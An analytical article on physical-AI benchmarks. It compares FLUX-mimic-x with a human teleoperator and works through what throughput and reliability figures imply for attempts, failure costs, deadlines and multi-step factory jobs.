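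GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. The models did much worse at household chores. Together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ever put all the laundry in the washing machine.

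Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November, uses jobs such as making milk tea, preparing coffee and scanning goods at a till. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that none of nine language models finished any of 16 complete jobs when controlling a simulated two-armed robot on a mobile base, with one attempt at each job.

The models then tried the same jobs with two free-floating grippers, so they did not have to control arm joints or a base. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in moving a real robot's body, but the models failed most jobs even when they didn't have to do that. Fable 5.2 took about five hours per job.

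Errors accumulate over a job, as they do when a robot clears a pile of planks. Opus 5.5 completed 48.75 percent of 80 subtasks that each started from a correctly prepared scene. At that rate, five independent subtasks in a row would all succeed less than 3 percent of the time. Opus 5.5 did better, completing two of 16 jobs, probably because some jobs were easier than others. In a complete job, the model also has to work with the results of its earlier steps, and loosely pressed coffee grounds or a badly placed cup can spoil all the later steps.

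To check that their simulator was realistic, the benchmark's developers also tested a method that avoids most of the waiting for a language model. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. The developers refined the programs in simulation, then ran them unchanged on a real two-armed robot. The programs called the model only at set stages to locate objects, while ordinary control software handled the movements. The robot succeeded in 85.6 percent of attempts, and its success rate on each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. Between calls, such a robot can respond only to situations that the program covers.

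## The November 2026 test: what was measured and what the figures imply

According to the four public figures from the test, FLUX-mimic-x completed 3.08 successful tasks per minute with a reliability of 71.2 percent, and the teleoperator completed 1.83 with a reliability of 94.7 percent. The model completed 68 percent more successful tasks per minute even though it failed far more often.

No known public source identifies who ran or paid for the test, or describes the robot, the tasks, the number of attempts, the time limits, the training data, or the number and skill of the teleoperators. The closest published experiment is mimic's study with BMW, which appeared the same month. But Chisari and colleagues tested FLUX-mimic rather than FLUX-mimic-x, reported no working speeds and did not compare it with a teleoperator. Outsiders therefore can't check the four figures, and any conclusions they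 draw from them are provisional.

Praxis-1 reportedly recovered from failed actions, but no recovery count, success rate or working speed is public for it. It also isn't clear whether it did the same tasks as FLUX-mimic-x.

Some of the missing details could change the result. *The VLA Reality Check* (2026), a set of slides about the PhAIL benchmark, warns that the operator and the surroundings affect outcomes, and recommends testing the competitors in the same session without telling the staff which is which. *Introducing PhAIL* says that the person who sets out the objects for the benchmark doesn't know which model is running. A teleoperator knows who is steering, but someone else could judge the finished work without knowing whether the human or the model did it. That would help with close calls, such as a part nearly all the way into its slot.

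The teleoperator's instructions also matter, because a person asked to avoid mistakes would work more slowly than one asked to finish as many tasks as possible. The 94.7 percent could reflect a cautious operator who might have worked much faster but failed slightly more often.

### Attempts and failures per minute

If reliability means successes divided by attempts, and the organisers pooled all the attempts, then dividing throughput by reliability gives attempts per minute. The rest of the table follows from that figure.

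| | FLUX-mimic-x | Teleoperator |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per minute | 3.08 | 1.83 |
| Reliability | 71.2% | 94.7% |
| Attempts per minute | 4.33 | 1.93 |
| Average time per attempt | 13.9 s | 31.0 s |
| Average time per success | 19.5 s | 32.8 s |
| Failures per minute | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| Average time between failures | 48 s | 9.8 min |
| Failures per 100 successes | 40 | 6 |

The model made 2.24 attempts for every one the teleoperator made. That speed advantage is believable because SAIL, the Georgia Tech system for speeding up policies, worked at 1.8 to 3.3 times its demonstrators' pace on real robots. Teleoperators in PhAIL needed 10.5 seconds to move each item from one bin to another, about a third of the time the teleoperator needed here, so probably either these tasks were longer or the robot was harder to steer.

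The 13.9 seconds is an average over successful and failed attempts, and the two may have taken very different times. Chisari and colleagues ended an attempt when the robot had been stuck on one stage for 30 seconds. If every failure in the November test had lasted exactly 30 seconds, the successes must have taken only about 7 seconds each, since

0.712 × 7.35 + 0.288 × 30 ≈ 13.9.

In that case, the developers could raise throughput a great deal by making the robot give up sooner. If it abandoned failing attempts after 10 seconds, it would complete about 5.3 tasks per minute without getting better at grasping. But if failures were quick, for example because the robot dropped parts after 5 seconds, successes would have taken about 17 seconds and giving up earlier would gain little.

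Toloka's *Measuring real world performance in physical AI* defines reliability as how long a system works before it fails or needs human help. That is a length of time, so it can't be the definition behind a percentage, but the organisers could also have counted the share of longer runs in which nothing went wrong. If each run consisted of five tasks, 71.2 percent of runs would go perfectly if each task succeeded 93.4 percent of the time, because 0.934⁵ ≈ 0.712. FLUX-mimic-x would then have failed about 0.22 times per minute, roughly a sixth of the figure in the table.

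### If the scores are averages across tasks

The calculation also breaks down if the organisers scored each task separately and then averaged the scores. Say a robot does two tasks:

- On a short task it makes ten attempts per minute and half of them succeed, for 5 successes per minute.
- On a long task it makes one attempt per minute and 90 percent succeed, for 0.9 successes per minute.

The average throughput is 2.95 per minute and the average reliability is 70 percent. Dividing one by the other gives 4.2 attempts per minute, but the robot actually averaged 5.5. The error arises because dividing the averages gives

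Σ *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is the number of attempts per minute on task *i* and *p*ᵢ is the success rate. This is an average of the attempt rates that gives more weight to tasks on which the robot succeeds more often. Here the quick task was the less reliable one, so the result was too low.

Pooled results also depend on how much of each task the organisers included, even when the robot's performance on each task stays the same. If the robot spends an hour on each of these two tasks, its pooled reliability is 54 percent and its throughput is 2.95. If it makes 100 attempts at each, its reliability is 70 percent and its throughput is only 1.27, because the long task takes up most of the time.

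The choice between averaging results by task and pooling all attempts may hardly matter for reliability. Chisari and colleagues averaged FLUX-mimic's success rates on the four tasks with dexterous hands and got 82.8 percent. Pooling the attempts gives 65 successes out of 78, or 83.3 percent. The two figures are close because each task had about the same number of attempts. The choice matters more for throughput, because a single quick task can dominate the average.

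Even with these averages, the person could have been faster at most of the tasks. Suppose there were three tasks, and the person completed 1.5, 1.5 and 2.49 per minute, while the model completed 1.2, 1.2 and 6.84. The averages would be 1.83 and 3.08, exactly as reported, although the person was faster at two of the three. There is no evidence that this happened, but only separate results for each task could rule it out.

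### Whether the lead could be luck

If 71.2 percent is a plain ratio of successes to attempts, FLUX-mimic-x made at least 52 attempts, the smallest number that can produce a ratio that rounds to this figure (37 out of 52). On the same assumption, the teleoperator made at least 19, since 18 out of 19 is 94.7 percent. At the speeds in the table, those minimums would have taken the model about 12 minutes and the person about 10. If the percentages are averages across tasks, there could have been fewer attempts.

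In a test of that minimum size, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be wide, at about 58 to 82 percent for the model's reliability and 75 to 99 percent for the person's. Even so, if the two were equally reliable, the person would come out this far ahead only about 3 percent of the time. With 500 attempts, the model's interval would narrow to about 67 to 75 percent.

The model's lead in throughput has a larger margin. If its pace stayed the same, its reliability would have to fall below 42 percent before the person caught up, and 42 percent is well outside even the wider interval. Its pace could also vary, but its average of 13.9 seconds would have to rise above 23 seconds to cancel the lead.

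If only one teleoperator took part, more attempts would measure that person's speed more precisely but wouldn't show how fast other operators are. Another operator who was 1.7 times as fast and equally reliable would have matched the model.

The 71.2 percent is lower than the 82.8 percent that FLUX-mimic achieved in the BMW study. This may be because mimic gave up reliability for speed, but a different mix of tasks could also explain the whole difference, since FLUX-mimic's results in the study ranged from 61.1 percent on the cable to 100 percent on the strut covers.

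### What each failure costs

So far, a failure has cost only the time spent on the attempt. In a factory, someone may also have to fetch a part, clear a jam or restart a machine. Let *T* be the average time per attempt, *p* the chance of success and *c* the extra time lost with each failure. The robot needs 1/*p* attempts per success on average, and (1 − *p*)/*p* of them are failures, so

time per success = *T*/*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

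The time per success is 19.5 + 0.404*c* seconds for FLUX-mimic-x and 32.8 + 0.056*c* seconds for the teleoperator, where *c* is the number of seconds lost to each failure. When *c* is zero, the model is 13.3 seconds faster per success. Each additional second lost per failure reduces that lead by about 0.35 seconds, so the two are equal when *c* is about 38 seconds.

| Extra time per failure | FLUX-mimic-x: successes per minute | Teleoperator: successes per minute |
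|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 1.83 |
| 10 s | 2.55 | 1.80 |
| 30 s | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| 38 s | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 1 min | 1.37 | 1.66 |
| 2 min | 0.88 | 1.52 |
| 5 min | 0.43 | 1.21 |

If a dropped part falls back into the bin, the robot can pick it up again and *c* is close to zero, so the first row applies. If it lands elsewhere on the table and takes 10 seconds to retrieve, the model is still about 40 percent ahead. A part that rolls onto the floor may not delay the robot at first, because it can move on to the next one. But after an hour there would be about 75 parts on the floor, compared with six for the teleoperator.

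If a failure stops a production line, however, and restarting it takes two minutes, the teleoperator completes over 70 percent more tasks than the model. If restarting takes five minutes, the model spends most of its time waiting and completes about a third as many tasks as the teleoperator.

The table adds the same amount of time for each failure, whether by the model or the teleoperator, which probably favors the model. A teleoperator is already watching and can often fix a mistake through the robot at once, whereas a robot working alone may have to wait for someone to notice. If the teleoperator's failures add no extra time, the model's break-even point drops from 38 seconds to 33.

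Failures can also cost money. If a minute of the robot's work is worth one euro, 38 seconds are worth about 64 cents. A failure that ruins a part worth more than that would cancel the model's advantage, even if the robot never stopped. If every failure ruined a part, the model would ruin about 404 parts for every 1,000 good ones, and the teleoperator about 56.

The model compares better with teleoperation when human time is the scarce resource. Teleoperation occupies a person for the whole 32.8 + 0.056*c* seconds, while the model needs someone only after a failure, for 0.404*c* seconds per success if help arrives immediately. The break-even point is then about 94 seconds instead of 38. If each failure takes a minute to fix, for example, the robot produces less with the model than with teleoperation, but each success takes 24 seconds of a person's time instead of 36.

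### Meeting a deadline

On a line that moves at a fixed pace, a robot must have each part in place before the next one arrives, and finishing earlier gains nothing. Neither Chisari and colleagues nor Black Forest Labs, which announced FLUX-mimic's tests at Audi, give the cycle time, minimum success rate or limit on human interventions that BMW or Audi would require. We therefore can't say whether 71.2 percent would be acceptable at either company.

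The arithmetic can still show how speed might make up for unreliability. Suppose there are 60 seconds per part, and a failed part stays within reach. FLUX-mimic-x has time for four attempts of 13.9 seconds, and the teleoperator has time for only one of 31. If each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier failures, the chance that the model succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.288⁴ ≈ 99.3 percent,

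compared with 94.7 percent for the person. The model is less reliable per attempt but more reliable per part.

However, robots often fail repeatedly for the same reason. Suppose instead that one part in five lies in a position the policy can't handle, and that it succeeds 89 percent of the time with the rest. A single attempt still succeeds 71.2 percent of the time, since 0.8 × 0.89 = 0.712. But extra attempts can't bring the share of finished parts above 80 percent. The table compares the two cases, assuming every attempt takes the average time.

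| Time available per part | Teleoperator | FLUX-mimic-x, independent attempts | FLUX-mimic-x, one part in five impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 30 s | 0% | 91.7% | 79.0% |
| 45 s | 94.7% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| 60 s | 94.7% | 99.3% | 80.0% |
| 75 s | 99.7% | 99.8% | 80.0% |

The last column may be more accurate. Black Forest Labs says FLUX-mimic grasps again after a miss, and FLUX-mimic-x probably does too. If the organisers allowed this within an attempt, 28.8 percent of attempts failed even though the robot could regrasp. More tries of the same kind would then help less than the independent calculation suggests. A list of how many attempts each part needed would show whether this is right, but none is public.

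### Jobs with several steps

If a job has five steps that each succeed independently 71.2 percent of the time, all five succeed about 18 percent of the time (0.712⁵). At 94.7 percent per step, all five succeed about 76 percent of the time. A model would need a success rate of about 99 percent per step to complete 95 percent of such jobs without a mistake.

How much this slows the work depends on what happens after a failed step. The table gives the average time per finished five-step job, assuming each step takes as long as one attempt in the November test.

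| After a failed step | FLUX-mimic-x | Teleoperator |
|---|---|---|
| The robot repeats that step | 97 s | 164 s |
| The robot starts the whole job again immediately | 215 s | 183 s |
| The robot finishes the job, then starts again | 379 s | 204 s |

The model is much faster if it can repeat a failed step and much slower if nobody notices the mistake until the end. In that case, the person is already faster when the job has three steps. Detecting failures early therefore saves a lot of time on long jobs. With five steps, it saves the model more than two and a half minutes per finished job, even if the robot has to start over.

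Real steps aren't fully independent. If a few badly placed parts cause most of the failures, those failures cluster in the same jobs, and more jobs finish without a failure than if the steps were independent. Fewer jobs do when a sloppy step makes later steps harder, as in the complete jobs of Robots' Last Exam.

### Throughput or reliability

The main argument for judging robots by throughput is that people who run factories ultimately want finished products. Throughput also doesn't depend on how evaluators count attempts. If a robot misses a part, grasps it on the second try and places it correctly, one evaluator might record a single success and another a failure followed by a success. The first would calculate a reliability of 100 percent and the second 50 percent, but both would record one completed task in the same amount of time.

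Throughput depends on when the clock runs, though. If the organisers stopped it after each failure while someone put the parts back, the 3.08 tasks per minute exclude the delay that would matter most in a factory. A short test may also miss problems that appear only over a long shift. Toloka argues that the relevant measure is how many units per hour a system can sustain in continuous operation. At the November rates, an eight-hour shift would produce about 1,480 successes and 600 failures, but we can't tell from the four figures whether the robot would keep up that pace.

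Reliability matters because someone may have to deal with each of those 600 failures, and a person who has to help every 48 seconds can't do much else. *Is Physical AI Ready?*, the press release that introduced PhAIL, therefore replaces the success rate with the average time between failures or "assists" (when a person has to step in), which it reports alongside units per hour. On these measures, FLUX-mimic-x would score 185 units per hour with 48 seconds between failures, and the teleoperator would score 110 units per hour with almost 10 minutes between failures.

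But not every failure needs a person. If FLUX-mimic-x could fix nine out of ten failures by itself, it would need help only about every 8 minutes. The public figures don't separate failures the robot could fix from those it couldn't, and that distinction determines whether it could work without someone standing next to it.

Time between failures also makes a faster robot look less reliable. FLUX-mimic-x failed about 12 times as often as the person per minute, but only 7 times as often per finished task and 5 times as often per attempt. A robot that worked twice as fast with the same success rate would have half the time between failures but no more failures per part. Failures per finished part are therefore the fairer measure for a factory that needs a fixed number of parts.

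The success rates used in research don't help much in deciding how reliable a robot needs to be. Playground, for instance, tracks how many benchmark tasks the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time. FLUX-mimic-x falls short of 80 percent, but even at that rate it would fail about once every 70 seconds at its present pace.

Failing less often also raises throughput, so reliability and throughput are less opposed than they may seem. The gain is largest for unreliable robots, such as those controlled by language models in Playground's projection. FLUX-mimic-x has much less to gain. If it kept its present pace and every attempt succeeded, it would complete 4.33 tasks per minute, 40 percent more than it does now.

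A developer may still have to choose between speed and reliability. A slower version of FLUX-mimic-x that took 20 seconds per attempt and matched the teleoperator's 94.7 percent success rate would complete 2.84 tasks per minute. It would rank below the actual model in a contest scored on throughput alone, but it would complete more tasks in any factory where each failure causes a delay of more than about 5 seconds.
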